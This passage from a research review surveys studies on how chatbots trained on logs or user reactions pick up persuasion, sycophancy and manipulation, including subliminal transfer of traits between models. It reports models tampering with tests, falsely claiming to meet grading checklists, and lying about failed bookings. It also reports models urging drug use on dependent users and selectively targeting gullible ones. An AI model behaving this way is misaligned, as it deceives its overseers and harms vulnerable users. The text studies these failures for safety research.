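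The annotators only read the replies, so the study did not test influence on users. But it showed that adding a reward can make a student copy its source more closely. If the source were a manipulative sales bot, a student trained this way might copy more of the manipulation than an ordinary clone would.

### Copying persuaders and choosing persuasive replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested two uses of logs with much more capable language models. British adults talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them on a political issue. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

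In one condition, the model was trained to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This added only 0.26 points to the average change in opinion, which could easily be chance. In another, the researchers used 56,283 logged conversations to train a reward model that predicted, at each turn, how much the person's opinion would change. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one with the highest predicted change. This added 2.32 points. The same method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

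Imitation may still be able to pass on persuasion. The unmodified models already had instructions to persuade, so imitation had to add to the effect of those instructions. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations. A conversation may also end in a large change of opinion because the person was easy to persuade, and copying its replies would not help persuade anyone else. A reward model avoids some of this problem because it compares possible replies to the same person at the same moment.

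The reward model had less effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves fewer options to choose from. They found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A language model can also supply persuasive moves that are missing from the logs. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) started with recorded conversations about donating to charity and about mental health. A language model read each finished conversation and suggested what the speaker should have said instead. A second model, fine-tuned on the logs, wrote how the conversation might have continued. The researchers then used offline RL to train an agent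 on the real and invented conversations, and it greatly outperformed existing agents in a user study.

Offline RL still needs some examples of effective behavior to combine, so the researchers added invented conversations. Deleting persuasive passages from a chatbot's transcripts would therefore offer less protection if engineers then used a language model to improve the remaining conversations.

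Developers now use reward-based training to teach models to persuade. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) describes a price-negotiating model that experts rated above a version trained only by imitation. Some of its replies were more persuasive than the model answers in its training data, and the improvement held in a live test with real customers. *DiPS* (2026) uses offline RL on logged dialogues to choose a persuasion policy at each turn when urging people to evacuate in an emergency.

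*ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuader through live conversations instead of logs. Training over many turns proved difficult, so it rewards each argument by how much it shifts the listener's agreement in the next reply. This gives the persuader a direct incentive to influence people, even though the reward looks only one reply ahead.

### From games and short chats to engagement

The people in the Overcooked studies had good reason to cooperate, since they also wanted a high score and picking up a nearby plate took almost no effort. Users of a feed may have interests that conflict with the operator's, and they can ignore an item or leave. Hong, Levine and Dragan raise this conflict of interests, citing recommenders that pursue the wrong objective and influence people in ways that waste their time and polarize them.

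Learning was also much easier in the game than it would be in a feed. The agent had six possible actions, and the logs showed within moments whether a partner had taken the plate. 25 games were enough under those conditions. A feed may choose among thousands of items, and whether a user returns next week depends on much besides what the feed showed today. Companies have far more data, but these experiments cannot show whether it is enough to learn influence whose effects take weeks to appear.

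The political conversations are closer to the kind of influence that matters for engagement, because some of their effect lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the opinion change produced by GPT-4o remained. That model was instructed to persuade but had no special training on logs. A chatbot that someone uses every day has many chances to add to the effect of a single nine-minute conversation, although later conversations might also weaken or reverse it.

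## Experiments on traits passed from one language model to another

In the experiments described so far, any behavior that a student copied from its source was visible in the logs. Work on language models since 2025 has found that a student can also acquire a trait of its source from outputs that have no apparent connection with the trait, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. If a company deletes every manipulative conversation from its old chatbot's transcripts before it trains the next one, that may therefore not fully prevent inheritance.

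### Owls in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published their experiments in *Nature* in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central one, which works as follows:

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, for example through a standing instruction to love owls. This model is the source.
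2. The source does an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any output that refers to the trait or contains anything besides numbers.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains to predict the remaining outputs.
5. The researchers ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favorite animal is.

Researchers train a control student the same way on numbers from the unmodified model. If the first student shows a stronger preference for owls than the control, the difference must come from the model that generated its numbers, so it counts as inheritance.

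Cloud and colleagues found that models trained on another model's outputs acquired that model's preferences, and that misaligned behavior could pass in the same way. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to math problems.

This is consistent with the theory of behavior cloning, which does not determine how a clone behaves outside the logged contexts. Here, those contexts are all lists of numbers.

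Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect on models whose weights anyone can download, using 10,000 filtered outputs per trait. The effect was strongest for politicians. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the version trained on numbers from a source instructed to favor him. Inspecting the data would hardly have helped, since a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at telling the numbers of a source that favored pandas from the control numbers, where guessing scores 0.5.

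But the effect was also erratic. Students trained on data from models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Traits passed more weakly through chess moves than through numbers, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Training also sometimes damaged the student. After training on numbers from models that favored an animal, Qwen gave a valid answer to only about half of the questions about its favorite animal, down from 99%.

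*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models came to prefer the source model's favorite city, animal or color, as well as similar ones. If the same held for manipulation, an auditor who tested a student only for the source's exact tactics could miss related ones.

### How a trait can travel in unrelated data

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a change in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it reads text. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations can push a model toward a trait. Researchers call such a list a steering vector, although what it steers is the model and not the user. For the source, Blank and colleagues computed

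v_source = average over prompts x of [h(x, trait instruction) − h(x, neutral instruction)],

where h stands for the activations. For the student, they took the average change in activations between the start and end of training. The two vectors pointed in much the same direction.

To test whether the vectors mattered, the researchers removed v_source from the source's activations while it wrote its numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the trait's effect on the student. They also reset the finished student's activations along its own vector to their original values, which removed more than half of the trait-related behavior.

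On this account, an instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the source writes next. A student can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction as the source's, and the shift also changes what it writes about animals. A student trained from a different starting model represents cats differently, so the same shift would not help it predict the numbers.

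The account also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that students mostly acquired those that a steering vector could induce in the original model. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the original model's stated favorite, and students acquired none of those preferences.

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank adapters, which confine each change to a few directions, and not when training could change all the weights freely. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of data also matters. With 25,800 number lists from a source model that preferred cats, a fully trained student named the cat as its favorite 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full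 training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small data set many times did not have the same effect.

A chatbot with a million daily users produces 500,000 replies in well under a day. A test on a small sample of its logs could therefore find no transfer even though training on all of them would produce it.

### When the student starts from a different model

Many companies retrain the same underlying model several times before they replace it, so an old and a new chatbot often share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer through numbers when the two models started out different, but later results are less clear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer through numbers between small models with different initial weights, and even between models with different architectures. Feng and colleagues also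 found weak transfer between different models.

Traits appear to pass between models more easily through broad conversations. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Draganov and colleagues obtained such transfer when the source answered questions on many subjects. Feng and colleagues describe the dispute that followed. A filter had removed answers that mentioned the source's preference, but language models and people could often still find subtle signs of it in the remaining answers. If those signs explain the transfer, the student learned from meaning that the filter missed, and any model able to understand the text could do the same.

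Chat transcripts are more like Draganov's data than like lists of numbers. Switching to a different starting model would remove most of the hidden signal that Blank and colleagues describe, but it would not remove wording that subtly flatters the user.

### Tested remedies

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The student minimizes

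cloning loss + λ · KL(original model ‖ student),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed on the outputs the student is learning from. They set λ to 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then reduced it gradually to zero. The table shows averages over five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, in percentage points relative to the original models. The probability of naming the source's favorite animal is an average over the whole of training.

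| Training | Change in naming the animal, from numbers | Change in naming the animal, from math solutions | Gain in math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +3.0 | +3.32 | 23.0 |
| With the early penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | 22.2 |

The penalty did little harm to performance on average, although one model's math gain was 7.3 points smaller. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, presumably because the student had already begun to acquire the trait. Rewording the source's prompts failed to block the trait in many cases. Freezing some of the network's layers reduced transfer only partly and hurt math performance.

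Feng and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since every training restraint they tried could strengthen the transfer. Much of the conflict comes from what each restraint limits. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalize changes in the student's predictions for the source's outputs, and those changes carry the trait. Feng and colleagues mostly penalize large changes to the weights. They suggest that this favors simple solutions, and a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the data than memorizing thousands of lists. They also report the settings that gave the strongest transfer. However, in a third setup, where the student learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model also increased transfer. A developer would have to measure a penalty's effect on the actual training run.

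Hu and colleagues look for the trait before training instead. Suppose s* is the source's hidden instruction. The original model's expected loss on the source's outputs, when it receives an instruction s, is a constant plus

KL(model given s* ‖ model given s).

This is lowest when s equals s*, so searching for the instruction that best predicts the data should recover something close to the original. In tests on animal preferences, 18 of 20 searches returned an instruction that named the right animal. The search could find the trait even in data that had not passed it on to a student model.

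An engagement optimizer's habits would be harder to uncover this way. They come from training on users' behavior, so there may be no short instruction that describes them.

### Traits that show in the data

Much of an engagement optimizer's behavior, such as flattery, would be visible in its transcripts. Developers can now measure how strongly a text is associated with flattery inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations on replies that show a trait and on replies that do not. Developers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait.

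Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a closely related method to look for the origins of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They obtained a unit vector v from pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's stated opinion, and scored each training example as

s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v,

where a(x) is the example's average activation and μ the average over all the training data. A positive score means that the example resembles agreement more than the typical example does.

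The experiment covered three families of small models whose developers have released intermediate versions and most of the training data. It also included tests after each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses in two tests. One uses requests for personal advice, and the other measures whether the model abandons a correct factual answer when challenged.

| Model | Test | Before supervised tuning | After supervised tuning | After preference training |
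|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Advice | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | Advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | Advice | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |
| SmolLM3 | Pushback | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| OLMo 3 | Pushback | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Pushback | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |

In these models, flattering advice was already common by the end of supervised tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers. The four data sets with the highest scores in every model family also came from that stage. Many researchers instead blame sycophancy on preference training, a later stage that rewards the answers people like.

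More advanced models, which had been through preference training, generated a sizable part of the small models' training examples. The small models may therefore have inherited a habit that training for approval produced in the advanced models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues cannot test this because the developers of the advanced models have not published their training in detail. In a preliminary check, data made from human preferences scored lower than either the supervised or the preference data, which fits the idea but does not establish it.

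High-scoring examples were full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the vector may partly measure cheerfulness. A filter built on it could remove friendly replies and keep a dry one that is good at stopping the user from leaving. Adding the vector to SmolLM3's activations raised the model's sycophancy rating from 23 to 50 out of 100, but the same intervention barely changed OLMo 3.

### Copied exploits

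A trait can spread well beyond the examples that taught it. Some of the clearest cases involve reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In the task studied in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can either solve a math problem or tamper with the test that checks the solution. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts for supervised training and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filter keeps successful tampering along with correct solutions. *Countdown-Code* reports that student models learned to tamper even when only 1% of their examples showed it, and that later reinforcement learning brought the behavior back and amplified it.

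A team that keeps only its chatbot's longest conversations has the same problem. The filter keeps conversations whether they were long because they were useful or because the chatbot discouraged the user from leaving. If the team later trains the student on engagement, a habit that was at first too rare to notice could become common.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) contains a similar case. A student model first imitated answers that another model had written to satisfy a grading checklist, and then trained by reinforcement learning against such checklists. It increasingly claimed to have met the requirements instead of meeting them. By the end, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a student that had learned from the other model's feedback on the student's own attempts. When the grader ignored bare claims of success, the imitating student's score fell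 from 0.830 to 0.404.

Copied exploits can also spread to more serious situations. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which cheating did only minor harm. It then cheated in 78% of tasks where cheating caused significant harm, up from 28%. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations in which an assistant games its instructions. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models later exploited unfamiliar tasks, but only some became misaligned more broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that reward hacking on real coding problems led to deception elsewhere.

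How far a habit spreads depends on the model being trained. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that models in the GPT-OSS family carried exploits over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Some of the damage is also easy to undo, as in the OpenAI experiments, where a small number of correct examples suppressed the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code. According to the paper, this may not work for every kind of misalignment.

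*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes estimating a data set's unintended effects before training, from the data and the untrained student. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such predictions and concludes that they are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

### From a preference to a plan

A preference for owls is a much simpler trait than the ability to bring someone back every day for a month, but a simple trait is enough to reproduce the source's strategy when that strategy is simple. In the toy world, a student that had acquired only a tendency to choose bait would follow the best ten-step policy exactly.

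The simulated recommender that polarized its users did something more complicated. It first showed them articles from the opposing side, then switched to articles from their own. In the earlier example, this earned 19.9 clicks from a strong left-wing user, while a fixed preference for either side would earn at most 12. A student would therefore have to learn when to switch.

A steering vector might still carry some strategies of this kind. The vector is fixed, but its effects vary because the network combines it with everything in the conversation. A vector with the same effect as the instruction "keep the user talking" could make a model flatter one person and leave another in suspense, using what it already knows about people. A single vector seems less likely to carry a detailed schedule that the source worked out by trial and error on millions of users. Blank and colleagues found that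 instructions that no steering vector approximates well did not pass to the student at all.

Subliminal learning can pass on skills as well as tastes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the source had trained on counting letters in words, which many language models do badly. A student that trained only on the source's answers to general instructions became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. With a new source and a different way of training the student, the gain was 32.5 points. A control student, whose data came from a model without the letter-counting training, did not improve. However, counting letters takes a single answer and does not depend on what another person does next.

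*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on behavior over many turns. One language model tries to raise money for a cause from another, which has $100 and is told to keep as much as it can. Each model takes up to ten turns. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate two stronger models, using 595 turns from games in which those models had obtained money. Against opponents held back for testing, the small model got 43.6% of the money before training and 68.0% afterwards.

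So cloning can pass on success at persuasion in conversations of several turns, at least when both parties are language models. Imitating persuasive conversations added almost nothing in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but there the listeners were people and the models already had instructions to persuade them. The gain in the money game is uncertain because it comes from a single trained student and 48 matched comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 40 points. Part of the gain may come from learning how the game works, since the experiment had no comparison student trained on unsuccessful or neutral games.

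A better result over ten turns also doesn't show that the student learned a ten-turn plan, because a more effective opening message could produce most of the gain. In the larger tournament that supplied the transcripts, the first concession largely decided the outcome. Models that first gave $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when they first gave between $25 and $50.

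Training on persuasion also had a side effect. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant does the persuading. When this model was the one holding the money, it gave away 83.5% of it, compared with 12.4% before the training. The dialogues contained almost no examples of the assistant refusing a request, which seems to have made the model refuse less often. A company that trains on its old chatbot's most engaging conversations should likewise test for changes unrelated to engagement.

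These outcomes all fall within one conversation, as does the one in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), which trained small models on about 1,700 successful persuasion dialogues and counted a success when the listener explicitly agreed. No published experiment appears to have cloned a chatbot tuned for return visits and checked whether the clone uses tactics that bring people back. Studies of subliminal learning have also mostly tested a single transfer from source model to student. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call for research on whether traits survive several rounds of transfer, as they would have to in a chatbot that its developer keeps retraining on its own transcripts.

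A direct test would tune one copy of a model for return visits and another for answering well, then train a separate student model on each copy's conversations. Repeating the test without the conversations that readers judge manipulative would show how much of any difference between the students depends on visible tactics. The users, real or simulated, would have to be free not to return after a session, because otherwise a tactic for bringing them back could have no measurable effect.

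## Experiments on language models trained on users' reactions

In the toy world, a clone of the coin flip learned to open every session with bait just from being trained on only the highest-earning sessions. Chatbot developers can filter transcripts the same way. They let a model talk to users, keep the conversations that drew good reactions, train the model to imitate them, and repeat with the new model. Each round uses an ordinary supervised loss with no reward in it, so the objective comes in through the choice of data.

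### What the filter adds

Let q₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y in context x. Let k(x, y) be the chance that the user reacts well enough for the developer to keep the reply. With unlimited data, a model trained to imitate the kept replies ends at

q₁(y | x) = q₀(y | x) · k(x, y) / K(x),

where K(x) is the average of k over the model's replies in that context. The formula for return conditioning has the same form, but there an operator can still change the request after training. Here the filter has fixed it.

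If the developer repeats the process with the same standard, a reply's probability after n rounds is proportional to q₀(y | x) · k(x, y)ⁿ. The same policy maximizes

E[log k(x, y)] − (1/n) · KL(q ‖ q₀).

Repeated filtering therefore has the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model, and the penalty gets weaker with every round.

Suppose 5% of a model's replies flatter the user, and the developer keeps 30% of those and 10% of the rest for training. Flattery makes up 14% of replies after one round of training, 32% after two, 59% after three and 93% after five. In this calculation, a tactic the model never uses stays at zero, though a real network may pick it up by generalizing from related tactics.

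The filter also determines the time horizon. For example, if the developer keeps only the conversations of users who came back the following week, k depends on events a week later.

A common variant has the model write N replies to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this weights each reply by Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the share of the model's own replies that score lower. With two candidates, a behavior becomes a fifth more common if replies showing it outscore 60% of the model's replies on average. No behavior can more than double in one round with two candidates, because even a reply that always wins has only two chances to appear.

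### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The experiment had four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user wants support for a harmful habit such as drug use or gambling.
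- In booking assistance, a user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error.
- In action advice, a user is unsure whether to do something risky, decides after hearing the chatbot's reply, and then reports back.
- In political questions, a user asks for an opinion in words that reveal their own.

In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, marked the best-rated sixteenth as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, and updated the model using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The table shows the average rating before and after training.

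| Setting | Chatbot replies per conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model told a chef with a history of overdose to take a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit. It reported failed bookings as successful, and it praised Stalin to a user who seemed to favor political violence. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

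KTO also learns from bad examples, so it does more than the plain filter described above. But in early experiments, Williams and colleagues used simple supervised fine-tuning on only the best conversations and got similar results, although training was slower and less reliable. Supervised fine-tuning was therefore enough to produce the behavior once users' ratings had selected the examples.

Only some of this behavior is steering. In the therapy setting, users already want approval, and the chatbot supplies it. In the action-advice setting, the chatbot changes what the user does, which raises its later ratings. This fits the report's definition of steering, over a horizon of two replies. For example, one user asks whether to skip a dose of medication after an organ transplant. The trained chatbot plays down the risk, the user skips the dose and enjoys the day, and the next reply gets a better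 rating.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harmful behavior did not increase much. No setting rewarded the chatbot for return visits. But when the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it once wrote that it should validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy." They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

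### A harmful minority of ratings

Few real users of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, whose approval can be won by harmful means, with users who are not gameable. The chatbot received a short profile of each user. These profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

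Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the others properly. Its average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. A model trained only on gameable users got a rating of 1.42 from the others, low enough that a company would notice the problem at once.

A filter can magnify the influence of a small group like this. If 2% of users reliably gave top ratings and a company kept the highest-rated sixteenth of its conversations, those users could supply almost a third of the training examples.

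The profiles made targeting easy, so the researchers also tested less obvious cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the difference faster than it had with the original profiles. In a second version, the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. In a third, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to tell the groups apart by their second message, and it made many mistakes. In both the second and third versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, compared with about 20% of those with other users.

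### Benchmarks, safety data and filters

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The model scored 0.14 and 0.31 for sycophancy and 0.12 for toxicity before training. The version that targeted 2% of therapy users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. The benchmarks contain nothing like the profile of a dependent user, so they never trigger the behavior.

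The behavior did spread to other situations that rewarded it. A model trained only on action advice learned to lie about bookings, and its average rating in that setting was 7.68, versus 2.91 for the original model. An auditor could therefore find the problem without the original training prompts by testing the model with users who reward the same kind of behavior.

Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It did improve the benchmark scores, to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data worked.

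The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried guiding it with a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the filter led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of booking. When one user wondered whether the subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the model agreed that they could be and suggested watching a trailer first, without mentioning the booking error. The judge often did not flag such replies, although it had instructions to treat hiding errors as deceptive.

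In therapy conversations, the veto removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned to give harmful advice from the borderline ones that remained. Deleting the worst transcripts from a log may fail because the judge misses subtler tactics or because the model trained on the log behaves more harmfully than its examples. Screening with persona vectors would have to address both problems.

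The simulated users' feedback encouraged harmful behavior more strongly than real users' feedback would, because the booking tool always failed and risky actions always turned out well. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to show that this behavior can emerge, and they leave open how common it would be in practice.

### A single pass on what an audience preferred

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a milder procedure, with one round of training and no negative examples. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 sources per task, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while role-playing 20 different people.

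In the plain supervised version, the model was trained to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. A second version, called text feedback, used the same examples but also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages.

Both kinds of training made the messages slightly more successful. Averaged over the two models, the supervised versions won 53.2% of comparisons with the original models in sales, 53.3% in elections and 54.1% on social media. The versions trained with text feedback won 53.2%, 54.0% and 55.0%. People also chose the Llama model's pitches after text feedback over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

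El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check for harmful content in messages about new sources. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged. They define disinformation as any number or statistic that does not appear in the source.

| Behavior | Model | Untrained | Supervised | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
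| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase, most of which came from the supervised version. Predicting the audience's thoughts made messages a little more successful on average but had no consistent further effect on honesty.

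The increases sound larger in relative terms because many of the counts are small. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is a change from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and its supervised version was no better at selling. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the supervised Llama model and the rise from the Llama model with text feedback.

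El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The repetition also shows roughly how noisy the results are. With the same instructions, the untrained Qwen model had a disinformation rate of 1.66% on social media in one set of experiments and 2.70% in the other. The supervised model's rate of 3.97% is 139% higher than the first figure but only 47% higher than the second. The evidence for more populist language is much stronger, because such language was common to begin with and increased for both models and both audiences.

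### Pool, selection and rounds

A model that flatters or deceives after training on users' reactions may have done so before that training, learned it from users' choices, or drifted into it over repeated updates. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

Tests before training show which behaviors a model already produced. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the original model often agreed with users about politics and sometimes gave harmful action advice, but behaved well in the other two settings. Llama's 7.78% in the table above was also measured before any audience had made a choice.

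Many real pools probably contain a lot of flattery, since Yang and colleagues found it common by the end of supervised tuning. The evidence on when it first appears is mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but a later check of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the finding.

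The experiment with favorite colors gives the clearest evidence for selection. There was no reason to expect the original model to encourage drug use in people who like red and discourage it in people who like blue. The users' ratings linked the advice to favorite color, so the difference in treatment must come from them.

The closest equivalent in El and Zou's experiments is the change of audience, since the models, tasks and amount of training stayed the same. The supervised version of Qwen produced 22% more disinformation in elections when one audience chose the examples and 12% less when the other did. But the two sets of experiments also used different random samples, which could explain part of the gap.

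Selection cannot easily explain the largest supervised increase in that study. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by a factor of 2.4, but choosing between two messages can at most double a behavior, and only if every post with an invented number was chosen. Chance or a side effect of fine-tuning must have contributed, but El and Zou did not train a model on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much.

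The effect of repeated rounds is harder to isolate. In the study by Williams and colleagues, harmful behavior grew from round to round, but each round also added new conversations and more training. A fair control would train for just as long on only the first round's conversations. El and Zou show that one round can be enough to increase harmful behavior slightly. The much larger changes that Williams and colleagues found could come from the repeated rounds, the negative examples or the more gullible users.

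*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of repeated training rounds. Its simulated users praise clear and useful answers and accept refusals without complaint. The researchers continuously update the model on this feedback and report that misalignment can still build up. If so, repeated retraining could make a company's chatbot worse even if its users never reward bad behavior.

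### Training on real reactions

Real users react far less often than simulated ones. At Meta, users give a heart to about one chatbot message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million logged messages to train a model that predicts how likely a message is to get a heart. They chose hearts partly as a proxy for return visits, because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

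They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the replies that scored best among four attempts, with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The logs stayed fixed throughout. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one.

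The new versions' replies sounded more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies also contained more goodbyes. Users often give a heart when they sign off, so logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart. The word appeared in 0.7% of the original model's replies and 2.8% of those from the version with the larger weight. That version sometimes responded to a series of unclear messages with a goodbye every time. Replies from both new versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original model's.

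Optimizing a signal that correlates with return visits produced a chatbot that cuts conversations short. Han and colleagues did not report whether its users came back more often. The experiment shows that training on fixed logs of real reactions can change a chatbot's manner. They measured tone, helpfulness and safety but not sycophancy or manipulation, so it does not show that the chatbot steers users.

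Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and compared the result to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Its developers judged such signals too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning but kept them as one of the scores for ranking candidate replies, so users' reactions can still influence which reply is chosen.

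Public chat logs have the same biases. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, so continued conversation becomes part of the reward. Users also react badly when a model rightly refuses a request, and correcting for this improved the reward model's results on safety tests. Han and colleagues had the same problem with refusals, and filtering their data barely helped.

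Training on users' reactions does not reliably improve a model's answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the feedback that users' follow-up messages gave about earlier replies. The content of this feedback improved the models' answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Users rated conversations that could disempower them, by weakening their judgment or control, more favorably than conversations in general. Keeping only the well-rated conversations for training would therefore raise the proportion that could disempower users. The study did not train a model on the ratings, so how much a model would learn from them remains untested.

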